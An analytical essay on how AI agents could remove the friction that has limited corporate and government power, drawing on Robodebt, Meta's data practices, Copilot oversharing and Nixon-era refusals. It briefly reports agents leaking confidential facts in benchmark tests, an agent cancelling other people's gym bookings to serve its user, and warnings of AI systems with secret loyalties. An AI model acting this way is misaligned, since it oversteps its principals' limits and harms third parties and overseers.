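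Enforcement has been slow. In November 2023 Meta began offering Europeans a choice between paying for a service without ads and agreeing to personalized ads, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for not also offering an equivalent version that used less data. The fine equaled about half a day of Meta's 2024 revenue. *A First Take on the European Commission’s DMA Decision Against Meta* explains that the fine covered only the model in use from March to November 2024. The decision did not cover the free option with less personalized ads that Meta added later.

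The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes a further revision that officials accepted and that Meta would introduce in January 2026. It lets users choose between sharing all their data for fully personalized ads and sharing less for more limited ones. *Meta's latest consent-for-ads model still unlawful according to consumer groups’ analysis*, by the European consumer organization BEUC, concluded that the new design's wording and layout still prevented free and informed consent. BEUC asked for periodic penalty payments, which would make delay more expensive than a single fine does.

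Seven years after the German decision, the parties were still arguing over how to word the request for users' consent. Meta is allowed to combine the data of everyone who agrees, so the barrier protects people who read the screen and refuse, but does much less to limit the company's overall power.

### Whether Facebook could track its own data

A purpose rule works only if the company knows where its data goes. In 2021, Facebook's privacy engineers warned in an internal document that the company did not know this. They compared user data to ink poured into a lake and asked how anyone could put it back in the bottle. They wrote that the company lacked enough control over its systems to promise that "we will not use X data for Y purpose", although regulators expected it to. Facebook told Vice that the document left out the company's extensive controls and so did not show a breach of the law.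 One of those controls was a flag that travels with data whose owner has opted out of advertising.

Similar evidence came from an American lawsuit, in which a court-appointed expert asked two experienced Facebook engineers in March 2022 what personal data about 55 of the company's subsystems might hold. One of them, Eugene Zarashaw, doubted that any single person could answer and said it would take "a significant team effort" (The Intercept, 2022). He explained that the engineers rarely drew diagrams of how data moved, because the code often served as its own documentation. Meta replied that it was no surprise that one engineer did not know where all user data was stored.

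This disorder was a form of friction, but it did little to protect users. Facebook's advertising systems could draw on the data without anyone understanding the whole, while a court or regulator had to pay for a team of engineers to find out what had happened. Agents could reduce that cost. If the code is the only documentation, an agent could read it to trace where a phone number goes, and the company would have a weaker excuse for not knowing.

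### What workplace agents find

Companies have good commercial reasons to let agents search across their systems. In *Tear Down Data Silos!*, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng gives the example of a business that records clicks on its emails with one software vendor and purchases with another. An agent that can read both could work out which emails lead to sales. Ng complains that vendors make data hard to extract so that customers won't leave, and reports that one wanted more than $20,000 for a key to his team's own customer data. Such a barrier protects the vendor's income. It may also protect the privacy of the people in the records, but only by accident and only until someone pays the fee.

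A company's AI agent can expose confidential files without breaking any access rule. Suppose a manager saves a list of planned layoffs in a shared folder and accidentally leaves it open to all 3,000 employees. Nobody opens the list for two years because nobody knows it is there. Then someone asks the AI assistant whether the Leeds office will close, and the assistant uses the list to answer.

Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* describes oversharing as the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot, its workplace assistant. Copilot gives users no new permissions, but it makes their existing ones "far more visible and efficient". The security company Concentric AI found in 2025 that employees had overshared 16% of business-critical data in the average organization using Microsoft 365, according to Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your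 Permissions Did*. Concentric sells tools to fix oversharing, so it has an interest in a high figure, and the figure includes overshared data whether or not anyone read it.

Before an organization can correct the permissions, someone has to find the mistakes. Microsoft offers a weekly scan, but by default it covers the organization's 100 most active sites, and a forgotten layoff list is more likely to be on an inactive one.

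Information can also leak between departments when a company trains a model further on its own documents to teach it the business. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft warn in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) that a model trained on several departments' files "flattens internal data silos". An employee who cannot open the personnel files might still get their contents from the model, and correcting the file permissions afterward would not remove those contents from the model.

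Where permissions are accurate, software can enforce them well. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites an experiment in which access rules built into a database cut leaks between customers from 0.2% of queries to none in 1,000. But it points out that blocking unauthorized searches doesn't control what happens to data the user is allowed to see. An assistant working for a manager may properly read a colleague's medical note while arranging cover, then wrongly mention the illness in an email to a client.

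*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of mistake in 125 simulated office tasks. In each task, an agent searched a user's emails, chats and meeting records, then wrote to someone on the user's behalf. The records usually held four facts that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not learn, such as the price at which the user would walk away from a negotiation. The table gives the results for four of the nine models.

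| Model | Tasks with at least one leak | Sensitive facts leaked | Needed facts passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 51% | 27% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 11% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 12% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 6% | 53% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least, partly because it passed on so little information of any kind. Models that conveyed more of the needed facts tended to leak more, but the correlation was only 0.40. GPT-4.1 was about as useful as Grok-3 and leaked in half as many tasks, so a company need not accept a high leak rate to get a useful assistant.

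The direction of the leaks matters more for abuse of power. Agents leaked significantly more when writing to a superior than when writing to subordinates. GPT-5, for example, leaked in 36% of upward tasks and 24% of downward ones. An employee who asks an assistant for a routine progress report could end up telling the boss about a coworker's private affairs without the boss having to ask.

These offices were invented, another AI model judged most of the answers, and companies have since released newer models. A more recent test suggests that the problem persists. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that the security company Cyberhaven gave agents 100 simulated publishing tasks and permission to post outside the company, and that they disclosed confidential information in 87 of them. Cyberhaven sells protection against such leaks. Its result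 is better evidence of the risk from agents that can publish without a person checking than of how often ordinary office assistants leak information.

An agent might also get around a bank's information barrier without opening a restricted file. If all staff can see each other's calendars, a trader's AI assistant could notice that three merger specialists had booked late meetings with the same client's lawyers and suggest to the trader that a deal was coming. Least privilege, the security principle of giving a program only the access its task needs, would reduce this risk, but only if someone recognized that calendars can reveal a planned takeover.

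European law still prohibits a company from reusing personal data for an incompatible purpose, whether a person or an agent does it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU's newer AI Act does not adequately deal with agents that carry personal data from one setting to another. To enforce the older rule, a regulator would need to know which records an agent opened and for which task. Facebook's engineers could not easily reconstruct this for ordinary software, but a company could require its agents to log it from the start.

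## Delay, paperwork and incomplete enforcement

After an official finds someone in the records, the agency must still send a notice, wait for a reply, consider it, and then collect the money or cancel the license. The delay gives people time to object or go to court before they suffer any harm. The cost of staff time makes officials concentrate on serious cases, and the paperwork leaves a record that someone can review later. AI agents can remove the delay and the staff cost while improving the record.

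Suppose a city fines people who build garden sheds without a permit. An inspector has to visit each property, which costs $300, so the city pursues only sheds that block fire lanes. Each owner gets a letter and several weeks to respond. An agent that compares aerial photographs with permit files could find the city's 6,000 illegal sheds and draft every fine in a day. The city would no longer have to decide which sheds matter enough to pursue, and owners could find the fine on their next tax bill. But if the agent logged every photograph and rule it used, an auditor could check the whole program far more easily than they could check an inspector's handwritten notes.

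### When an agency can punish every violation

Perfect enforcement means detecting and acting on every violation of a rule. Rozenshtein argues that the lack of it has limited the power of American presidents. With thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, prosecutors and agencies have had to pick their cases, which let them show mercy and consider context. The Supreme Court has held that judges generally can't review a decision not to enforce, because agencies have to ration their resources. If AI makes enforcement cheap, agencies lose that reason for holding back.

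Rozenshtein's example is a system that identifies every foreigner who has overstayed a visa and automatically starts a case against each one. The Constitution requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. A president could argue that this duty permits, or even requires, enforcing immigration law against everyone who violates it.

Rozenshtein adds that perfect enforcement would make the law harsher than Congress intended. Legislators set severe penalties expecting officials to ignore most minor violations. If officials stop ignoring them, total punishment rises without a new law.

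Suppose drivers in a town break a parking rule 50,000 times a year. The fine is $200, and wardens catch 2% of violations.

| Situation | Violations | Fine | Fines issued | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wardens catch 2% | 50,000 | $200 | 1,000 | $200,000 |
| Cameras catch everyone, and drivers don't change | 50,000 | $200 | 50,000 | $10 million |
| Cameras catch everyone, and violations fall by 80% | 10,000 | $200 | 10,000 | $2 million |
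| Cameras catch everyone, and the town cuts the fine | 50,000 | $4 | 50,000 | $200,000 |

Even if most drivers start obeying the rule, the town collects ten times as much as before. How closely this matches real laws depends on what legislators assumed, and Rozenshtein gives no evidence about particular statutes. The argument is most plausible where the penalty is large compared with the harm from one violation.

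The obvious remedy is to lower the penalty, as in the last row of the table. If a driver who used to face a 2% chance of a $200 fine now faces a certain fine of $4, the average cost of breaking the rule stays the same. This is also fairer, because 1,000 unlucky drivers no longer pay for everyone else. But it works only for penalties that officials can divide, which excludes deportation and criminal records. Lowering a penalty set by statute also requires legislators to act, while an agency can often start detecting more violations without new legislation.

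Defenders of full enforcement can also appeal to equal treatment. Police officers may stop drivers because of their race, whereas a camera records everyone who passes it. Rozenshtein accepts that automated enforcement could be more consistent, accurate and just than human enforcement, and that courts might therefore approve of it.

The equal-treatment argument holds only if the government pursues every violator. A mayor with a complete list of illegal sheds could fine only the owners who had signed a petition, and all of them would be guilty. Under the old system, the mayor would first have had to pay inspectors to find out which critics had illegal sheds. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI in government will require new rules on selective and vindictive prosecution. Such rules are most needed where detection is complete but officials can still choose whom to punish.

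### Australia's Robodebt scheme

The best-documented case of a government removing this kind of friction is Robodebt, which Australia used from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The Department of Human Services had compared benefit records with tax records since 1991. A mismatch did not prove that anyone had been overpaid, so a compliance officer had to investigate. That limited the department to about 20,000 cases a year, and it chose those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment.

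A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to demand evidence, later examined how the scheme changed this process. Its overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). While the scheme was still running, Meers, Durvasula and other staff of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, compared the new process with the old one in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*.

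| | Manual reviews | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 20,000 cases a year | About 20,000 letters a week from late 2016 |
| Who collected old pay records | A compliance officer, who could require them from the employer | The person accused |
| If nobody supplied pay records | Officer could average annual income after trying "every possible means" | Computer averaged income automatically |
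| Contact with staff | Part of every investigation | Discouraged, to save money |

The department expected to make about 783,000 assessments in the 2016–17 financial year, 39 times the old number. It could do so because it had stopped collecting fortnightly pay records from employers. Meers and colleagues called this decision "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system." An accurate assessment still required most of the work, but the people accused now had to do it.

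Averaging produced false debts because Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a student called Priya worked from July to December for A$2,000 a fortnight, then stopped working and claimed a benefit from January to June. The computer would spread Priya's annual income of A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight, the computer would calculate an overpayment of A$300 in each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit. Priya would receive a demand for A$3,900, possibly with a 10% penalty, despite owing nothing.

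Many people had irregular incomes like this. According to The Conversation, about 53% of Australia's casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied between pay periods. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

People could in principle correct the figures, but the reviews went back about five years, and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed. The department sent letters to old addresses, and in its 2015 trials only about 40% of people made contact. Staff designing the letters left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would have to respond online. Some people first heard of the debt from a debt collector.

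The manual reviews had also focused the department's effort on the cases that mattered most. The Royal Commission thought the 20,000 files officers had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money people actually owed. It could not tell how many of the debts recovered under Robodebt were smaller than the cost of collecting them.

### Four years of warnings

Critics had time to object to Robodebt. In 2014, before it began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and at least one report described a suicide.

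The Ombudsman investigated that year and concluded that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers then used this conclusion to answer critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people, including the former minister Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

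People who appealed to a tribunal sometimes won because the tribunal member held that averaging could not prove a debt. The department corrected those individual cases and otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. When a woman named Masterton took the department to the Federal Court in 2019, officials recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. The government changed its position only after its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, told it in September 2019 that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. In November the Federal Court declared the same in another case, Amato.

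The government expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.75 billion in debts. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million in June 2026, of which about 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million. That is an average of A$3,800 each. The payments are due before the end of the year, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

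Robodebt is strong evidence that the cost of manual investigation had protected people. It is weaker evidence for the value of delay, because four years gave the victims and their lawyers plenty of time, and officials used much of it to avoid a ruling. The government gave the Royal Commission more than 958,000 documents, which helped it show who had known about the legal problem, but by then the scheme had been over for more than three years.

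### Michigan's unemployment system

Michigan had made a similar mistake from October 2013 to August 2015, when it used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud, in many cases without human review. Like Robodebt, MiDAS sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a longer period, in this case a quarter, and treated the resulting mismatch as evidence of fraud. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and a failure to reply could lead to a finding of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest.

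The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and reversed about 93% of them. It also reversed about 44% of the findings in which staff were involved. Human involvement seems to have helped a lot, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud.

### What a capable agent would change

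Both systems applied fixed rules to payroll figures, and neither used a capable AI agent. They could not read a letter from an employer or notice from a student's file that the student had stopped working in January. An agent could now do much of what Australia's compliance officers used to do. It could write to employers, read photographs of old payslips, and explain a calculation by phone in the recipient's language.

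Robodebt's designers skipped the investigation to save money, and AI agents would largely remove that reason. If an agent could check a file for A$5, checking all 866,857 mismatches the department had identified for the first three years would cost about A$4.3 million. With those checks, most false debts like Priya's might never have arisen.

Better software would not have made officials tell Cabinet about the legal advice, and it might have helped an unlawful scheme last longer. Robodebt attracted attention because its mistakes were crude, and the online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to answer questions. An agent that made fewer obvious mistakes and handled complaints politely would have given journalists less to report.

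An accurate agent would also find many small debts that people really owed. A cleaner might have misreported a few shifts five years earlier and spent the money long ago. The Royal Commission doubted that many such debts justified interrupting people's lives. Under manual review, the department rarely had to decide whether to pursue them because it could not afford to. With a cheap agent, someone would have to set a minimum amount or a time limit. The Royal Commission recommended restoring a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, which Parliament had abolished in 2016.

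### Eligible people who never get benefits

The strongest argument against protecting friction is that most people meet it when they need help. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), the policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan describe three kinds of burden. People must learn that a program exists and whether they qualify, they must fill in forms and gather documents, and they often feel ashamed or anxious while doing so. Herd and Moynihan argue that politicians often create these burdens on purpose, to shrink a program without voting to cut it.

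Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied what happened when the US Social Security Administration closed local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16% while applications fell by only 10%, so the closures discouraged many people who would have qualified. The effect was largest for people with little education and for those with moderately severe conditions.

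In *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), Finkelstein and Notowidigdo ran an experiment with about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food aid but did not receive it. Over nine months, 6% of those not contacted enrolled, compared with 11% of those sent a letter about the program and 18% of those also offered phone help with the application. Simple assistance tripled enrollment, but most people still did not apply.

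The Pennsylvania results complicate the claim that paperwork hurts the neediest most. The people who enrolled because of the letter or phone help were healthier than those who enrolled without it, and they qualified for smaller benefits. Paperwork there had kept out some people with less need, while the office closures kept out many people the disability program was meant to serve. Neither result shows that paperwork reliably directs help to those who need it most.

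Reporting rules can do a lot of damage. In 2018 Arkansas began requiring some adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, to report that they were working or exempt. About 18,000 lost coverage within months. Sommers and colleagues (2019) estimated that more than 95% of the people the rule targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt.

The evidence that friction does harm is better than most of the evidence that it prevents abuse, because researchers can compare people who got help with a form to people who did not. Anyone who defends slow government in general therefore accepts a large, well-measured harm for a benefit that is much harder to measure.

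### Separating help from coercion

A possible reply is to remove friction when people want something from the state and keep it when the state acts against them. Robodebt shows that the burdens on officials and on the public can change separately, since in a single program the department reduced its own work and increased the work of the people it accused. A government could do the reverse by sending benefits automatically to people who qualify and requiring an official to gather proper evidence before demanding any money back.

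*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes AI tools that would reduce burdens on citizens. For example, when an agency refuses a disability claim, AI could explain which medical evidence was missing and how to appeal, replacing a standard letter that cites obscure regulations. Such a tool would not give officials any new power over the claimant.

Help and coercion are harder to separate when they depend on the same data. To pay Priya a benefit without requiring a form, an agency needs access to Priya's current wages. The same access would let the agency reopen old payments or tell the police where Priya works. The government can keep the benefit automatic and forbid the other uses, but Priya's protection then depends on a purpose limitation, a rule about what the data may be used for. Facebook's engineers said they could not reliably follow rules of this kind.

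Slowing state coercion also harms the people whom that coercion would protect. Suppose a landlord leaves 40 apartments without heating in January, and an inspector needs six weeks of paperwork before issuing a fine. The delay protects the landlord's rights at the tenants' expense. The same is true when employers withhold wages or factories pollute a river. Rozenshtein includes environmental and workplace safety rules among those that AI could enforce perfectly, and many workers would welcome such enforcement.

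The distinction therefore works much better for individual decisions than for whole agencies or databases. A useful test is how much other people would suffer if the state waited. If a welfare office takes another month to prove that a student was overpaid three years ago, nobody else suffers much, but tenants without heating can't wait that long. A single rule that slowed down or sped up all government action would treat these cases alike.

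### Actions that finish before a court can respond

People who think the government is acting unlawfully can ask a judge for an injunction ordering it to stop. They first have to learn what is happening, find a lawyer and file a case, and the judge needs time to read it. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI could let the executive branch act so quickly, and in so many places at once, that courts lose the chance to intervene. The people affected would have to seek a remedy afterward, which is harder to get, especially from the federal government, and may be worth little.

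Suppose a state misreads a new law and decides to suspend 100,000 nurses' licenses. Its staff can process 500 a day, and the nurses' lawyers need ten working days to obtain an injunction. By then the staff have suspended 5,000 licenses, and the injunction protects the other 95,000. If an agent suspends all 100,000 on the first morning, the injunction comes too late to prevent any of the suspensions.

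The judge could still order the state to restore the nurses' licenses, and the same agent could do that in a morning too. But by then the nurses might have lost two weeks' pay, and some might have lost their jobs. Speed is most dangerous where nobody can reverse the action. By the time a judge halted the IRS's arrangement with immigration officers, the officers already had thousands of taxpayers' addresses. Officials may still remember an address after a court forbids them to use it.

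AI could also speed up objections and court review. A nurses' union could use an agent to draft 100,000 objections, and a judge could use one to find the flaw they had in common. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility of giving courts better AI tools for this reason. But judges still have to hear from both sides and think about the case, so courts will probably remain slower than an agency that only needs to run a program. A legally required wait helps more than faster courts when an action can't be undone.

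### Making decisions easier to check

Caputo disputes the idea that procedure keeps government accountable. Courts and legislators often can't judge whether an agency's technical decision is right, so they check whether the agency followed the required steps. Over time, these steps have made government slow and even harder to understand. The US Environmental Protection Agency took three years to revise one number in its standard for fine-particle pollution. It had to process 700,000 public comments and wrote an introduction of about 200 pages, although the law asks for a "concise" statement.

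Caputo thinks AI could let outsiders examine the decision itself. A legislator's staff could ask an AI system which assumptions drove a cost estimate and how the estimate would change under different ones. Where an AI system makes benefit decisions, auditors could test it on thousands of cases. If a court ordered a correction to that shared system, every later case would benefit, whereas overturning a biased decision by one of thousands of human officials may not change how even that official decides the next case.

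Robodebt offers some support for this view. Once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the affected debts and cancel them together. But Robodebt also shows the risk of a shared system, since a single bad rule harmed hundreds of thousands of people. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* says the online system affected at least 200,000 people between November 2016 and March 2017 alone. The correction came more than two years later.

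Caputo accepts that the reasons behind an AI system's decision may be hard to interpret, and that an agency could use AI to write a convincing excuse after the fact. His remedy includes a file on each AI system that records its purpose, test results and versions, and a rule that some software changes must go through the same public process as changes to the agency's policy, because they count as such changes. Judges would give more weight to decisions from systems that the agency had audited properly.

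These measures would give reviewers a much better record. They would not by themselves give a nurse time to object before losing a license, or stop an agency from pursuing trivial debts. They also depend on officials disclosing the record honestly, which Australian officials did not do when the Ombudsman investigated.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations that address part of this problem. It proposed that departments publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and that a body with legal powers audit the systems. It also recommended that the tribunal publish important first-level decisions on social security. If the tribunal had published its decisions in 2017, a lawyer for one person with a Robodebt notice could have found the cases in which others had already won. Services Australia, the agency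 that now pays benefits, reports that the government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

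## Officials who object, refuse or leak

Robodebt went ahead even though government lawyers had questioned its legality before it began. In other cases, officials have stopped or exposed abuses by refusing orders, working slowly or telling outsiders. This friction comes from people's judgment, so it can survive when every record is easy to search. It exists because leaders need many people to carry out their plans and cannot watch them all.

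A refusal stops a plan only if the leader can't find someone else to do the job, whereas a single leak can expose the plan. Suppose each person who knows about an unlawful plan has a 2% chance of leaking it, whatever the others do. If the plan needs 50 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 64%. If it needs three people and an AI agent that never leaks, the chance falls to about 6%. People influence one another, and leaders choose staff they trust for secret work, so these figures only illustrate why the number of people matters.

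### Livermore's case for disobedience

In a December 2025 essay in The Regulatory Review, Livermore argues that even elected leaders should meet resistance from officials who raise objections, demand reasons or stall, because this protects the public from hasty or tyrannical decisions. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when subordinates don't do what their superior wants, and they usually look for ways to make them comply, a goal Livermore rejects for government.

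Livermore uses "algocracy" for a government in which algorithms support human institutions where people can still argue and push back. In an "algoarchy", automation has removed the places where people could resist, so a few people's orders reach the public unimpeded. Keeping some human staff does not prevent this if each of them works alone, approving a computer's decisions.

Livermore's main example is Albania, whose government announced that an AI avatar would choose the winners of all public contracts, worth more than $1 billion a year. He thinks this may be defensible, because corruption is a recognized problem there and comparing bids looks like a technical task. But contracts also distribute political power. Steering a contract to a relative is corrupt, but awarding contracts to a newly established community may help bring it into politics, and local officials can use contracts to build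 alliances against the ruling coalition. Software designed to prevent corruption might also prevent these political uses.

Livermore's contracting example is weaker than the general argument. Legislators who want to help firms from a particular community can openly reserve some contracts for those firms, and losing bidders can then challenge the rule. Livermore is more persuasive about disability benefits, where a caseworker can respond to circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

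### Refusals under Nixon

Some of the best evidence that refusals can work comes from Richard Nixon's presidency. In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of people who worked for or gave money to Nixon's election opponent, George McGovern. Dean wanted the IRS to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in a safe and later gave it to a congressional committee, whose staff found no evidence that the IRS had singled out the people on it.

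Nixon had tried to prevent this kind of refusal. In 1971 he forced out the previous commissioner, Randolph Thrower, who had resisted White House pressure. He said on tape that he wanted a successor who would go after his enemies, but the man he chose, Walters, also refused.

Yet between 1969 and 1973, staff in a special unit of the same agency did as their superiors asked and collected files on more than 11,000 people and organizations, many of them because of their politics. Walters's refusal protected the people on Dean's list, but the agency as a whole was not a reliable safeguard.

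Officials can also block an abuse for selfish reasons. In July 1970 Nixon approved the Huston Plan, which would have allowed burglaries and the opening of mail to gather intelligence on domestic radicals. J. Edgar Hoover objected, and Nixon withdrew his approval within days. Hoover was probably protecting the FBI more than anyone's rights. He had run COINTELPRO, and the independence that let him block the Huston Plan had also helped him keep COINTELPRO secret.

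In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, fired Cox that evening. The refusals caused a public outcry, and Nixon soon had to accept a new special prosecutor.

### Officials who carried out atrocities

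Large numbers of officials and soldiers have also carried out terrible orders. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his roughly 500 men to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a town in occupied Poland. He offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. The historian Christopher Browning, who studied the men's postwar interrogations, estimated that 10 to 20 percent of those assigned to the shooting got out of it, many after it had begun. The battalion still killed about 1,500 people that day.

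At My Lai in March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Some soldiers refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and got them out. The army reported a victory over enemy fighters. The public learned of the killings in November 1969, after Ron Ridenhour, a former soldier who had heard about them from men who were there, wrote to members of Congress.

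O'Keefe and colleagues count My Lai among many scandals that became public only because insiders spoke up. Others include the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and the surveillance programs that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Exposure led to investigations and reforms, but only after the victims had been harmed. We also can't learn from a list of exposed scandals how often insiders stay silent.

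The history supports only a modest version of Livermore's claim. Refusal worked best when a plan depended on a few senior officials who could manage without their jobs, and badly when a leader needed many people but could find enough who were willing.

### A president's preferences in every office

Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders as president and "nothing will happen." Rozenshtein thinks AI could end this frustration. Even the most detail-oriented presidents have had time for only 20 or 30 major issues and have left other decisions to a workforce of nearly 3 million. An AI model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts could apply the president's likely views to those decisions.

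Suppose an environmental official drafts a rule on wetland permits. The model compares it with the president's energy policy and flags a conflict, even though the president has never thought about wetlands. To keep the model accurate, staff would show the president a small sample of its decisions. The people who choose the sample and the training material would have a good deal of power, because they could present their own views as the president's.

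DiNapoli expects AI to give presidents more power by bringing information up to the Oval Office than by sending presidential opinions down to the agencies. The two uses would reinforce each other. With a model that reads the agencies' work, a president could learn that an office had not acted on an order it received three months earlier.

O'Keefe and colleagues identify four risks when the executive branch relies on AI. The first is less resistance to unlawful or unpopular orders. Human employees have consciences, fear prosecution under a later president, and have legal protection if they refuse to break the law. AI systems would by default have none of these reasons to refuse. Second, they would be built to guard government secrets, so leaders might give them the most controversial work, knowing they would not leak. Third, AI agents could coordinate and act too quickly for the courts to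 respond in time. Fourth, if an AI agent hacked a rival politician's email, the victim might be unable to show that the government was behind it.

Even when everyone knows which agency acted, officials might blame the software. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility is lost. They argue that ethics sinks result from how an organization is designed and that AI does not make them inevitable. An agency could, for example, name one official who answers for everything a particular AI agent does.

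The first risk assumes that agents will be obedient, and today's agents often are not. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that got its user into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's bookings. But this sort of disobedience does not protect the public. The agent got its user what they had asked for by ignoring limits the user would probably have wanted.

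### Watching officials

Leaders can also use AI to monitor the human officials who remain. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses because politicians cannot perfectly observe what they think or do. Governments now collect more data on their staff, and AI can merge and analyze records that used to sit in separate systems. Illiberal leaders can therefore find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. Practical obscurity, the difficulty of finding and combining scattered records, has protected officials too, and Nagawa wants the laws that safeguard their independence updated to replace that protection.

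In early 2025 the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them a chance to resign. It then asked employees to list what they had done that week and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein points out that the government could use the same method to search for dissent in every work email and chat message, where employees have little legal right to privacy, but does not say that DOGE tested anyone's loyalty.

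According to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026), a Chinese program called Zero Trust compared records from over 150 state databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offenses such as embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Bureaucrats can evidently resist being monitored, though some of these officials were probably protecting their own corruption.

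Monitoring systems also make mistakes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that rulers face a dilemma over how much suspicion should trigger action. Suppose 20 of an agency's 20,000 employees are leaking. A sensitive system might catch 18 of them and wrongly flag 1% of the others, or about 200 people. A cautious one might wrongly flag 10 people but catch only 6 leakers. A ruler may be willing to punish 200 innocent employees, since this would frighten their colleagues into silence. But the agency would lose skilled staff, and the purge might turn loyal officials against the ruler.

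### Replacing officials

A ruler who cannot trust officials might prefer to replace them with AI. *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) begins with Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor who ran onto a live Russian news broadcast in March 2022 with a sign against the invasion of Ukraine. In 2024 the head of the state network RT said that a growing number of its presenters were AI-generated. An AI presenter will never stage such a protest. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

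Dictators have often appointed loyal but mediocre people because talented subordinates are more dangerous to them. Gunitsky points out that a ruler who turned to AI for competence without that danger would depend on the engineers who run the systems, whose work the ruler cannot judge. The engineers could delay a warning or change which threats the system reports. In many countries they would work for foreign companies, whose governments can cut off access. In June 2026 a US export order led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models for everyone until the end of the month.

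*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that an AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leaders. It also warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A ruler would have reason to fear secret loyalties, but ordinary citizens would gain little from them, because an engineer who secretly controlled a government's AI might use it to help a rival dictator. A leak is also less likely from a small technical team than from a large bureaucracy.

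Automation is also limited because much repression is physical. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, argues that autocrats with excellent surveillance still rely on enforcers, who can shirk, defect or disobey. Their cooperation matters a great deal for arrests and for breaking up protests, but less for canceling a license, stopping a benefit or freezing a bank account, which software can do without sending anyone in person.

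### Officials who resist the voters

The strongest objection to protecting official resistance is that nobody elected the officials. Suppose voters choose a government that has promised to raise taxes on large estates, and officials who dislike the idea take two years to design the forms. They use the same methods as a clerk who stalls a governor's list of critical nurses. Livermore's essay gives no test for telling the two apart.

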